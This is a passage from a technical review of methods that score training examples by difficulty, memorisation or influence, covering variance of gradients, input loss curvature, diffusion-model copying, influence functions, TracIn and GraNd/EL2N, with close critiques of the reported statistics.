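| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.85 (0.75) | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.54 (0.46) | 0.82 (0.71) | 63% |

Agarwal and colleagues report that the difference in means is statistically significant on both datasets, with p below 0.001. This sounds more impressive than it is. The test asks whether the two averages differ, and with 40,000 correct and 10,000 shuffled examples it can detect a very small difference. On CIFAR-10 the standard error of the difference is

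$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54^2}{40{,}000} + \frac{0.75^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.008$$

so the observed difference of 0.23 is about 29 standard errors. But ranking compares individual examples, whose scores vary by far more than 0.008. The last column of the table estimates how often a random shuffled example scores higher than a random correct one, if both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. For CIFAR-10 the calculation is

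$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.85 - 0.62}{\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.54^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.25) \approx 0.60$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Tossing a coin would give 0.50.

The normal approximation is rough because, with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.54, it puts about one score in eight below zero, and a raw VoG score can't be negative. It also isn't clear which scores the table describes. The table's scores average about 0.67, while class-normalised scores average zero over the dataset, so they must be raw scores or some other variant. The released code has an option to take the absolute value of the normalised score, which would rank an unusually easy example as high as an unusually hard one.

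The top of the ranking should be better than 60% suggests, because the scores of images with shuffled labels are more spread out. Under the same approximation, about 45% of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the highest scores would have shuffled labels, compared with 20% in a random sample. An auditor who checked those 5,000 images would find errors usefully faster than by sampling at random, but would miss more than three quarters of them.

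Other scores seem to do much better. VoG's estimated AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random wrong label outranks a random right one, is about 0.6 here. *LiLAW* (2025), which proposes a way to weight examples when training on noisy labels, compares several scores on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong. After three epochs, the area under the margin (AUM) had an AUROC of 0.968, while GraNd, which uses parameter gradients, had 0.640. AUM is the label's logit minus the largest other logit, summed over training, so it needs no gradients.

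That comparison didn't include VoG and had a different share of wrong labels, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. EL2N had an AUROC of 0.918, but its area under the precision-recall curve in the same table was 0.316. That is worse than random ordering would achieve with half the labels wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the high AUROC.

Seedat and colleagues did include VoG among the 13 scores they tested. They added eight kinds of known fault to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, including wrong labels, corrupted images and unusual framing, and measured how well each score found the faulty examples. Scores that track the model's probabilities or logits during training did best overall. Scores that use gradients, such as GraNd, did well when few examples were faulty but fell behind simpler methods that need less compute as the share of faulty examples rose. They place VoG in the same class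 as GraNd and found no statistically significant differences between scores of the same class.

VoG's separation may be weak because it measures how much the gradient changes rather than how large it is. George and colleagues argue that a wrong label needs a narrow spike in the model's function. If so, the input gradient should be large once the model has fitted the label. Suppose the gradient at a pixel is 0.1 for the first half of training and 2 for the second half. Checkpoints from the whole run give a standard deviation of 0.95, but the last three give 0, even though the spike is still there. Late checkpoints may therefore work well for finding hard images but poorly for finding labels that the model memorised earlier.

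Results for parameter gradients are similar. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that the final model's gradient norm, like its loss, stops separating wrong labels from right ones once the model has fitted them. TracIn, a measure of influence that sums products of parameter gradients, kept most of its accuracy when it used five checkpoints spread across training, though its AUROC fell to 0.84 when 60% of the labels were wrong.

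### Unfamiliar and corrupted images

A good difficulty score might also flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether VoG does this on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. VoG ranked third of ten methods, with an average AUROC of 0.854. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, reached 0.899, and a version with adversarial training reached 0.959. Agarwal and colleagues object that both require training an extra model and don't scale well beyond small datasets, whereas VoG uses existing checkpoints.

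Their description of the test leaves the direction of the score unclear. For one of the measures, they say they multiplied VoG by −1 and treated the corrupted images as the positive class. Taken literally, this gives a good result only if corrupted images have lower VoG than clean ones, which is the opposite of what the method predicts. The sign flip may be a convention left over from confidence scores, which are high for familiar inputs, but anyone replicating the test would need to settle which direction is correct.

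They also compared VoG with the maximum softmax probability, the model's confidence in its top class. They tested three networks trained on CIFAR-10 on distinguishing CIFAR-10 test images from four other image collections and from random noise. The table shows the AUROC averaged over those five tasks.

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | VoG |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 0.851 | 0.914 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.868 | 0.898 |
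| DenseNet | 0.928 | 0.915 |

VoG was better than the confidence score by 0.026 on average, and in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Its results hardly vary between networks, so its advantage depends mostly on how well the confidence score does. With DenseNet, whose confidence was the most informative, VoG was slightly worse. It was also clearly worse on random noise with two of the three networks, even though a person would find noise the easiest of the five to recognise.

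VoG only weakly picks out the images in ImageNet-O. This collection has 2,000 images from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen because classifiers confidently assign them to one of those classes. The top quarter of VoG scores contained 30% of them (about 600 images), compared with the 25% (500 images) expected by chance. The bottom quarter contained 24%.

### Ordering the training data

Curriculum learning trains a model on easy examples first and harder ones later, so it needs a measure of difficulty. In medicine, earlier work asked experts to judge how hard each image was, which takes time and depends on their subjective experience. *Human not in the loop* instead uses VoG to measure difficulty when training a model to classify elbow fractures in X-rays. It trains a VGG16 network, computes VoG from epochs 26, 28 and 30, and uses the scores to decide how likely each image is to appear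 at each stage of a new training run.

The study compares this curriculum with ordinary training, with a curriculum based on radiologists' difficulty scores, and with an anti-curriculum that puts the hard images first. It reports comparable or higher performance with this curriculum on its two classification tasks. The anti-curriculum is an important control because it helps separate the benefit of starting with easy images from the effect of changing the sampling. However, the results come from five runs on one kind of X-ray, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

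A VoG curriculum also requires a nearly complete training run before the real one, because only the late checkpoints give scores that rise with difficulty. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training. For a small medical dataset, the extra run may be cheaper than paying radiologists to grade every image, but for a large model, the curriculum would have to improve the result considerably to justify it.

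## Does loss curvature find memorised examples?

Loss curvature measures how much an example's input gradient changes when the input moves slightly and the weights stay fixed, whereas VoG measures how much the gradient changes during training. In image classifiers, the examples with the highest curvature, averaged over training, are often mislabelled or very unusual images that the network has memorised. In image generators, curvature rises as a model starts to copy its training data, but it doesn't reliably show which images the model copies most.

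### Two ways to add up the curvature

The Hessian of the loss with respect to the input is the matrix of second derivatives

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 features, so its Hessian, $H$, has over nine million entries and has to be summarised. The eigenvalues of $H$ give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. They are positive in directions where the loss bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the eigenvalues, and $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$ is the sum of their squares.

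$\mathrm{tr}(H)$ and $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$ can rank examples in opposite orders. If $H$ has eigenvalues 3 and −3 for one example and 1 and 1 for another, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, but $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$ is 18 for the first and 2 for the second. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) uses $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$ to measure the size of the curvature regardless of its sign.

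Other papers switch between measures of curvature. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) states its theorems for $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ but measures $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$ in its experiments. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines curvature as $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$, but its appendix on the ImageNet experiments describes an estimate of $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. *Samples with Low Loss Curvature Improve Data Efficiency* (Garg and Roy, 2023) derives a formula for $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$, then measures how the gradient changes along a single direction, in which each pixel moves to raise the loss.

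### An estimate from pairs of gradients

Random vectors make it possible to estimate $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$ without computing the Hessian. Let each entry of $v$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. For any square matrix $A$,

$$\mathbb{E}[v^T A v] = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[v_i v_j] = \sum_i A_{ii} = \mathrm{tr}(A)$$

because $v_i v_j$ averages zero when $i \neq j$ and $v_i^2$ is always 1. Setting $A = H^2$, and using the fact that $H$ is symmetric, gives

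$$\mathrm{tr}(H^2) = \mathbb{E}[(Hv)^T(Hv)] = \mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2$$

The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the input gradient changes as the input moves along $v$, so two gradients approximate it:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hv) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}$$

Garg and colleagues drop the constant $h$, which doesn't affect the ranking, and average over $n$ random vectors and $T$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{Curv}(x) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x L_t(x + hv_k) - \nabla_x L_t(x)\big\|^2$$

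The two-feature Hessian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), for example, has $\mathrm{tr}(H^2) = 6$. The vector (1, 1) gives $Hv = (3, 1)$, with a squared norm of 10, while (1, −1) gives (1, 1), with a squared norm of 2. Their average equals the trace, 6, but either vector alone gives a poor estimate. Garg and colleagues use ten vectors and set $h$ to 0.001, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Scoring with ten vectors takes eleven input gradients per example, so scoring a dataset at every epoch takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as training on it. Garg and colleagues computed the score only every fourth epoch on ImageNet.

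### Why the score averages over training

Loss curvature, like loss gradients, shrinks as the label's logit rises further above the others, so a score computed at the end of training can miss a wrong label that the network has memorised. In the logistic example, $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$ is proportional to the square of $p(1-p)$, so it falls more than 60,000-fold as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.999 with the weights held fixed.

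Garg and colleagues observed this rise and fall in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The average curvature of the training images grew until the network began to overfit, at around epoch 20, and then declined. On held-out images it kept rising, because training never pushed their loss towards zero. (That difference can help an outsider work out whether an example was in the training set.)

Averaging curvature over all epochs includes the period before the loss flattens. Curvature at a single epoch just before overfitting matched an independent measure of memorisation as well as the running average did, so someone with little compute could score examples only at the epochs around that point. Curvature at later epochs matched less well, especially without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits how far apart the logits can grow.

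### Comparison with retraining

The independent measure comes from a definition that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2019, and it needs no gradients. Let $h_S$ be a model trained on the dataset $S$, and $h_{S\setminus i}$ a model trained on the same data without example $i$. The memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[h_S(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{S\setminus i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If 95% of networks trained with a picture get its label right, and only 10% of networks trained without it do, the score is 0.85. An ordinary picture scores close to zero because networks get it right either way.

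Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long, so Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, 2020) trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. They scored each example by comparing the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Garg and colleagues compared these scores with curvature from a single training run. The table gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

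| Dataset | Weight decay | All training images | Most memorised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | No | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Even unrelated lists of curvature and memorisation scores would have a positive similarity, because curvature is never negative and memorisation scores mostly aren't either. If the standard deviation of each list equalled its mean, that similarity would be about 0.5. Garg and colleagues consider the measured similarities high because the lists have 50,000 entries or more, but that reasoning would need scores that are negative as often as positive.

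The last column needs even more caution because it covers only the 5,000 most memorised images of CIFAR-100 and the 50,000 most memorised of ImageNet, which all have high memorisation scores. Any list of positive numbers that doesn't vary too much will have a high cosine similarity to a nearly constant list. A rank correlation would be a better test of a ranking. In the conference version of the paper, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) acknowledge that cosine similarity doesn't establish a correlation for individual examples.

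The result for all images is still informative, since a worse curvature score gets a much lower value. Garg and Roy's method, which measures curvature only at the end of training, had a similarity of 0.17 on CIFAR-100 with weight decay and 0.10 without it. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence for averaging over epochs. It probably is, but the two methods also differ in the direction they test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

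The reported reduction in compute is about three orders of magnitude, but that counts only training runs. With the extra gradients included, scoring CIFAR-100 at every epoch takes about as much compute as a dozen training runs, so the reduction compared with thousands of runs is closer to a few hundredfold.

### Conflicting duplicates and wrong labels

Curvature also revealed pairs of duplicate images with different labels, which the memorisation scores had missed. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to such pairs, as did 36 of the top 60 on CIFAR-100. One picture in CIFAR-100 is labelled both "girl" and "baby", and one in ImageNet is labelled both "folding chair" and "rocking chair".

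It makes sense that such pairs rank highest. If two copies are identical, no classifier can be confident of both labels, so the loss never flattens around them. If they differ by a few pixels, the network has to fit a boundary into the gap between them. The memorisation score handles identical copies poorly because a network's probabilities for the two labels can't add up to more than 1, so under Feldman's definition the pair's scores average at most 0.5. Garg and colleagues suggest that Feldman and Zhang's networks also hadn't trained for long enough to memorise everything.

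With weight decay, only a few of these duplicates reached the top of the curvature ranking, so Garg and colleagues recommend ranking a dataset both with and without it. Duplicates that share a label don't stand out either way, because they create no conflict.

Other high-curvature images were unusual rather than wrong, such as uncommon handbags, or showed several objects, such as red wine next to a corkscrew. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, dark clothes with little contrast tended to have high curvature. An auditor who deleted all the highest-curvature images would therefore remove a lot of good data, and more of it from some kinds of clothing than others.

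To test the scores against known answers, Garg and colleagues gave random wrong labels to between 1% and 10% of the training images. The table shows each score's AUROC for separating wrong labels from right ones. Confident Learning trains networks by cross-validation and flags examples whose labels disagree with the predictions of networks that weren't trained on them. Second-split forgetting, which Garg and colleagues added in 2024, measures how soon a network forgets an example when training continues without it. The last column uses one minus the model's confidence.

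| Dataset, share of wrong labels | Curvature | Confident Learning | Second-split forgetting | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| MNIST, 10% | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.945 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.900 | 0.815 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 0.909 | 0.831 | 0.948 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.910 | 0.834 |

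These results are much better than VoG's estimated 0.6 on shuffled labels, although the VoG test had 20% wrong labels and measured the gradients differently. Curvature does best when errors are rare. At 10% noise, Confident Learning does slightly better on both CIFAR datasets, and curvature beats plain low confidence on CIFAR-100 by less than 0.01. At this noise level, curvature offers little benefit for the eleven gradients it requires per image per epoch.

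The 2024 abstract's claim that curvature outperforms existing approaches to finding mislabelled examples holds on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100, where second-split forgetting did better at every noise level tested. Combining the two methods gave the best results on both CIFAR datasets, with an AUROC of 0.919 on CIFAR-100 at 10% noise. The comparison did not include AUM, the logit-based score that did very well in *LiLAW*.

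### What the theory proves

Curvature could indicate memorisation because it affects how well a model does on an example it wasn't trained on. Suppose the training set contains a close neighbour of example $i$. A model trained without $i$ has still seen the neighbour and fits it well. Between the neighbour and $i$, the loss can rise only through its slope and curvature, and the effect of the slope cancels out when averaged over displacements in all directions. If the curvature is also low, the model will do nearly as well on $i$ as on the neighbour, so it didn't need to memorise $i$.

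Ravikumar and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. For a dataset of $m$ examples and a loss between 0 and $\ell_{\max}$, they show that with high probability

$$|\mathrm{mem}(i)| \le \frac{1}{\ell_{\max}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}(H_{\setminus i})\big] + \frac{\rho\,\mathbb{E}\|\alpha\|^3}{6\,\ell_{\max}} + \frac{m\beta + (4m-1)\gamma + 2(m-1)\Delta}{\ell_{\max}}$$

Here $H_{\setminus i}$ is the Hessian at example $i$ for a model trained without it, and $\alpha$ is the displacement to the neighbour. The theorem assumes that the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $\rho$ as the input moves, that removing one example changes the average loss by at most $\beta$, that the loss on the training set differs from the loss on new data by at most $\gamma$, and that the trained model's loss is within $\Delta$ of the ideal model's.

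The inequality is too loose to show that curvature and memorisation are linked. In the proof, $\gamma$ is at least $2\ell_{\max}/m$, so the term with $4m-1$ alone comes to about 8. A memorisation score can't exceed 1, so the inequality would hold for any positive curvature, even if the two were unrelated.

The evidence therefore has to come from the experiments. Ravikumar and colleagues used 1,000 of Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks and 100 of their ImageNet networks. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorisation score and plotted the highest average curvature in each bin. The trend was clearly linear in the middle of the range and weaker at the ends. But an upper limit on memorisation for a given curvature implies a *lower* limit on curvature for a given memorisation score, so the relevant test would be the smallest curvature in each bin. The highest value also depends on how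 many images a bin holds, and it doesn't show how much curvature varies among them.

The theory also brings in differential privacy, a guarantee about how little a trained model can depend on any one example. Training is $\epsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing an example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. Taking "the model gets $x_i$ right" as the outcome gives

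$$\Pr[h_{S\setminus i}(x_i) = y_i] \ge e^{-\epsilon}\,\Pr[h_S(x_i) = y_i], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{mem}(i) \le 1 - e^{-\epsilon}$$

This result needs no assumptions about curvature or neighbours. It limits the score to 0.095 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, but only to 0.993 when $\epsilon$ is 5, which barely restricts it. In practice, private training may reduce memorisation more than the limit guarantees. Ravikumar and colleagues trained 240 private networks and found that the 500 most memorised CIFAR-100 images had scores well below the limit.

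A further theorem bounds the average curvature of a privately trained model by $\ell_{\max}(m+1)(1-e^{-\epsilon})$ plus a constant, under assumptions like those above. The data fit the predicted curve closely for values of $\epsilon$ from 5 to 100. Over that range, though, $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ rises only from 0.993 to 1, so the shape of the curve comes almost entirely from a separate formula fitted to the networks' losses. The theorem also doesn't imply the converse, that a model with low average curvature protects privacy.

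### Small training sets of easy examples

Curvature can also help choose which examples to keep. Garg and Roy selected the CIFAR images with the lowest curvature, at most 100 per class, and trained new networks on them with an added penalty on curvature. Their method beat other ways of choosing small training sets by up to 9%, though the penalty may account for some of the gain. The selected images showed typical, centred objects on plain backgrounds. More than 2,000 CIFAR-10 images had very low curvature in all six architectures tested, so the selection doesn't have to be repeated for each new network. These images emerged within five to ten epochs.

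This seems to conflict with *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, which keeps hard examples, and with Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, which found that memorising some examples significantly improves accuracy on similar test images. The size of the training set probably explains most of the difference. Suppose one truck in twenty is photographed from behind and the rest from the side. With ten pictures of trucks, side views are the best choice because they cover 95% of the cases. With 5,000 pictures, removing 250 side views does little harm, but removing the 250 rear views leaves the network with none to learn from. Garg and Roy say their method works best for small sets. Someone keeping most of a dataset should generally keep the hard examples, after checking them for wrong labels.

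Which examples to select also depends on the model's purpose. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) selects examples with low input gradient norms to train classifiers that are harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input. Hard examples often lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary, where such changes fool the classifier more easily.

Ranking examples may not require curvature. *Finding the Muses* (2025) reports that a curvature score takes two forward passes and one backward pass per example and random vector, and proposes using only losses logged during training instead. *Coresets from Trajectories* describes a similar method that keeps examples whose loss changes in step with the average loss on held-out data. This method typically matched or beat the leading selection methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Where it fell behind, it came within 1% of methods that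 need more computation.

### Models that generate images

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They learn to do this by reconstructing training images from noisy copies, so the loss is the reconstruction error and involves no labels. Memorisation here means that the model produces copies of its training images, which raises privacy and copyright problems.

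Sule and colleagues trained six of these models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images, and two more on 128 and 10,240 photographs of faces. They measured the average curvature on training and held-out images throughout training. At each checkpoint they also generated 10,000 images, and counted one as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

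Average curvature on the training images rose with the share of copies, but it began rising before any copying started, so it gave no clear warning. Curvature on held-out images was more informative. In the face models, it diverged from curvature on the training images at about the point where copying began to rise sharply. In the ImageNet models, it fell and then rose, while the ordinary held-out loss kept falling and gave no sign of a problem.

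Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative gap between the two averages passes a threshold:

$$\frac{|\text{training curvature} - \text{held-out curvature}|}{|\text{training curvature}|} \ge \varepsilon$$

This saves generating thousands of images at every checkpoint, but someone still has to choose $\varepsilon$. Waiting for the gap to peak would be too late, because it peaked at around step 100,000 in the ImageNet models, whereas the model trained on 128 images had started copying at step 3,000. Copying also fell sharply as the dataset grew. According to the appendix, copies made up as much as 99.8% of the output with 128 images, but no more than 19.9% with 1,024 and 0.57% with 2,048. The main text contradicts this by saying that every ImageNet model except the largest reached 100%.

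The results were worse for individual images. Images that a model had copied generally had higher average curvature than images it hadn't. But once copying was heavy, the model reproduced every training image, some far more often than others, and an image's curvature didn't predict how often, so an auditor couldn't use curvature to list the images most at risk.

Sule and colleagues respond by changing what the score should predict. Instead of counting copies, they ask how much more likely the model is to generate an image because it was in the training set:

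$$m(x_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_S(x_i) - \log p_{S\setminus i}(x_i)\big]$$

where $p_S$ and $p_{S\setminus i}$ are the probability densities of the images generated by models trained with and without $x_i$. This extends Feldman's idea to models without labels. They prove a bound on $m(x_i)$ whose main term grows with the squared distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour in the training set, multiplied by the curvature at $x_i$ of the model trained without it. An isolated image in a sharply curved region could therefore be strongly memorised. The bound also includes a constant that can grow with the size of the dataset, and Sule and colleagues describe it as a plausibility argument.

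To test it, they removed the ten most memorised images from the sets of 128 and 1,024, retrained, and compared the losses of the old and new models on those ten. The new model's curvature roughly followed the difference in loss for much of training, but stopped when overfitting became severe. Since all ten images were heavily memorised, the test can't show whether curvature separates memorised images from the rest. The remedy also requires retraining without the images in question, and curvature was supposed to avoid that computation. An experiment that needs less computation would be to average each image's curvature over all of training, as Garg and colleagues did for classifiers, and see whether the average predicts copying better than the curvature at one checkpoint.

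## How is ranking by influence on training different?

An input gradient measures how a trained model responds when the features of an example change, while influence measures how the model would change if the example counted for more or less in training or were left out.

In linear regression, two training examples can have the same input gradient but very different influence on the model. Suppose 90 training examples have the features (1, 0) and 10 have the features (0, 1), and the loss is half the squared error. Each of the model's two weights then equals the average label of one group. Suppose also that the prediction is too high by 1 for one example in each group. The input gradient of the loss is the error times the weight vector, so it is identical for these two examples, and the parameter gradient has a norm of 1 for both. But removing the example from the large group shifts a weight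 by 1/89, while removing the one from the small group shifts a weight by 1/9. The second example therefore has about ten times the influence of the first, a difference that can't be computed from either gradient alone.

### A derivative with respect to an example's weight

An influence function is also a derivative, but the thing that varies is the example's weight in the training loss. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from robust statistics. Write $\theta$ for all the model's weights and $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n$ training examples, then add a small extra amount $\epsilon$ of the loss on example $z$:

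$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\,\big[R(\theta) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\big]$$

At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(z) = 0$, so

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z), \qquad \frac{dL(z_{\text{test}})}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^T H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

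Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss with respect to the model's weights, not the input Hessian, which measures the loss's curvature around an example. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, which turns the second formula into an estimate of how the test loss would change without $z$.

The Hessian accounts for the other training examples. In the regression above, it is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1, so its inverse multiplies the two parameter gradients by 1.11 and 10. The formula then predicts shifts of 1/90 and 1/10, close to the true 1/89 and 1/9. The first weight shifts less because 89 similar examples constrain it, compared with only nine for the second. Koh and Liang call this effect the "resistance" of the other examples.

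The Hessian of a model with a million weights has a trillion entries, so it is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test example's gradient, using only products of the Hessian with vectors. They do this once per test example, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points out that it also assumes the loss is strictly convex in the weights, which isn't true of deep networks. Koh and Liang checked the formula on a convex model, logistic regression on MNIST, by retraining without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. They repeated the check with 100 images on a convolutional network, but continued training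 from the existing weights instead of starting afresh, which is a less demanding test.

Influence scores depend on which prediction you want to explain. Han and colleagues, for example, compute a separate set of scores over the training data for each test sentence. To get a single ranking of the dataset, you have to choose a set of test examples or use self-influence, which is an example's influence on its own loss.

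Koh and Liang also derive a measure that combines the two kinds of derivative:

$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^T H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This has one entry per feature of the *training* example, and each entry estimates how the loss on the test example would change if someone altered that feature and retrained the model. One could display the entries as a saliency map, but the map would show influence through training rather than the trained model's response to the image.

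### A path from a baseline dataset

Influence functions can also saturate. Under squared error, an example that the model fits exactly has a loss gradient of zero, so its influence on every prediction is zero. *Integrated Influence* illustrates this with a curve that passes exactly through a training point A. Deleting A and refitting leaves the curve unchanged, so A is assigned no influence on a prediction right next to it, even though A and its two neighbours jointly hold the curve in place. Zero is the correct effect of removing A alone, but it doesn't describe well what A contributes together with its neighbours.

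The proposed remedy is the counterpart of integrated gradients:

| | Integrated gradients | Integrated Influence |
|---|---|---|
| What changes along the path | The features of one input | The labels of all training examples |
| Baseline | A reference input, such as a black image | The same training inputs with altered labels |
| What gets a score | Each feature | Each training example |
| What the scores add up to | Output at the input minus output at the baseline | Test loss after normal training minus test loss after training on the baseline labels |

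Let $t$ run from 0 at the baseline labels to 1 at the real labels, and let $\rho_i(t)$ be the label of example $i$ on the way. The score of example $i$ is

$$I(i) = -\int_0^1 G(t)\,H^{-1}(t)\,J_i(t)\,\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}\,dt$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the model's weights and $J_i$ measures how the parameter gradient of example $i$ changes with its label. Reading from right to left, the label moves, the best weights move in response, and the test loss moves with them.

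The method trains the model for a few epochs to do badly on the test example while still fitting the training data, then uses this altered model's predictions as the baseline labels. It then moves the labels to their real values in a few steps, training for about one epoch at each step, so in practice the scores add up only approximately. Under squared error, the ordinary influence function is the same calculation with a single step, starting with the model's own predictions as labels.

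Integrated Influence beat other methods by a wide margin in one test and by small margins in two others. In a synthetic regression with noisy training labels, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.768 with the losses of models retrained on random subsets, compared with 0.423 for influence functions. For a small network on MNIST, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.10, so neither method predicted the losses well. At finding flipped labels in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Integrated Influence had an AUROC of 0.736, barely above the 0.728 of TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections.

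### TracIn: adding up the steps of training

TracIn follows the path that the weights took during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracking Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) first defines an ideal form of influence, which assumes that each training step uses one example. The influence of $z$ on a test example $z'$ is the total fall in the loss on $z'$ over all the steps that used $z$. The influences of all the training examples on $z'$ add up to the loss on $z'$ before training minus the loss after it, much as integrated gradients add up to the change in output.

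A step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$, so it lowers the loss on $z'$ by roughly $\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z')$. On MNIST this estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. Replaying a whole training run takes too much compute, so the practical version adds up the products at saved checkpoints:

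$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla_\theta L_k(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta L_k(z')$$

This formula has no Hessian and doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

The dot product of two examples' parameter gradients indicates whether a training step on one raises or lowers the loss on the other, which the size of a gradient alone does not. In the logistic model with weights (1, 2), the examples B = (0.5, 0), C = (−2, −1) and D = (4.5, −2) all have label 1, and the model gets C badly wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on D lowers the loss on B by about 0.032, nine times as much as a step on B itself. A step on C, which has the largest parameter gradient of the three, raises the loss on B by about 0.037. The step on D also raises the loss on C.

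TracIn and influence functions also treat duplicates differently. If a dataset contains two copies of an important example, deleting one changes little, so an influence function gives each copy a low score. TracIn gives both copies credit because the model was updated on both. Influence functions are more relevant for deciding what to delete, but they can give a low score to each example in a large group of near-copies that together have a strong effect.

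Setting $z' = z$ in TracIn gives each example a single score, its self-influence, equal to $\sum_k \eta_k\|\nabla_\theta L_k(z)\|^2$. Mislabelled examples should score high because the model mostly has to learn their labels from the examples themselves. Garima and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. The top 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer of the network.

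This is a good result because the network had fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so its final loss would have been small on most of the wrong ones. Using earlier checkpoints made it possible, and different checkpoints revealed different errors. The 30th checkpoint flagged more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th flagged more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

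### GraNd, EL2N and a bug

GraNd and EL2N don't need a test example either. The justification for GraNd in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* is a limit on how much one example can matter in one training step. Removing example $j$ from a step changes the fall in loss on any other example $z^*$ by about $\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z^*)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_j)$, and a dot product can't exceed the product of the norms:

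$$\eta\,\big|\nabla_\theta L(z^*)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_j)\big| \;\le\; \eta\,\|\nabla_\theta L(z^*)\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L(z_j)\|$$

Only the last factor depends on $j$, so ranking by it orders the examples by the largest effect they could have. A low score guarantees a small effect on that step, but an example with a high score may also have little effect, because its gradient may be perpendicular to those of the other examples. EL2N replaces the gradient norm with the size of the prediction error, which gives a similar ranking if the logits' gradients with respect to the weights are roughly perpendicular and of equal size.

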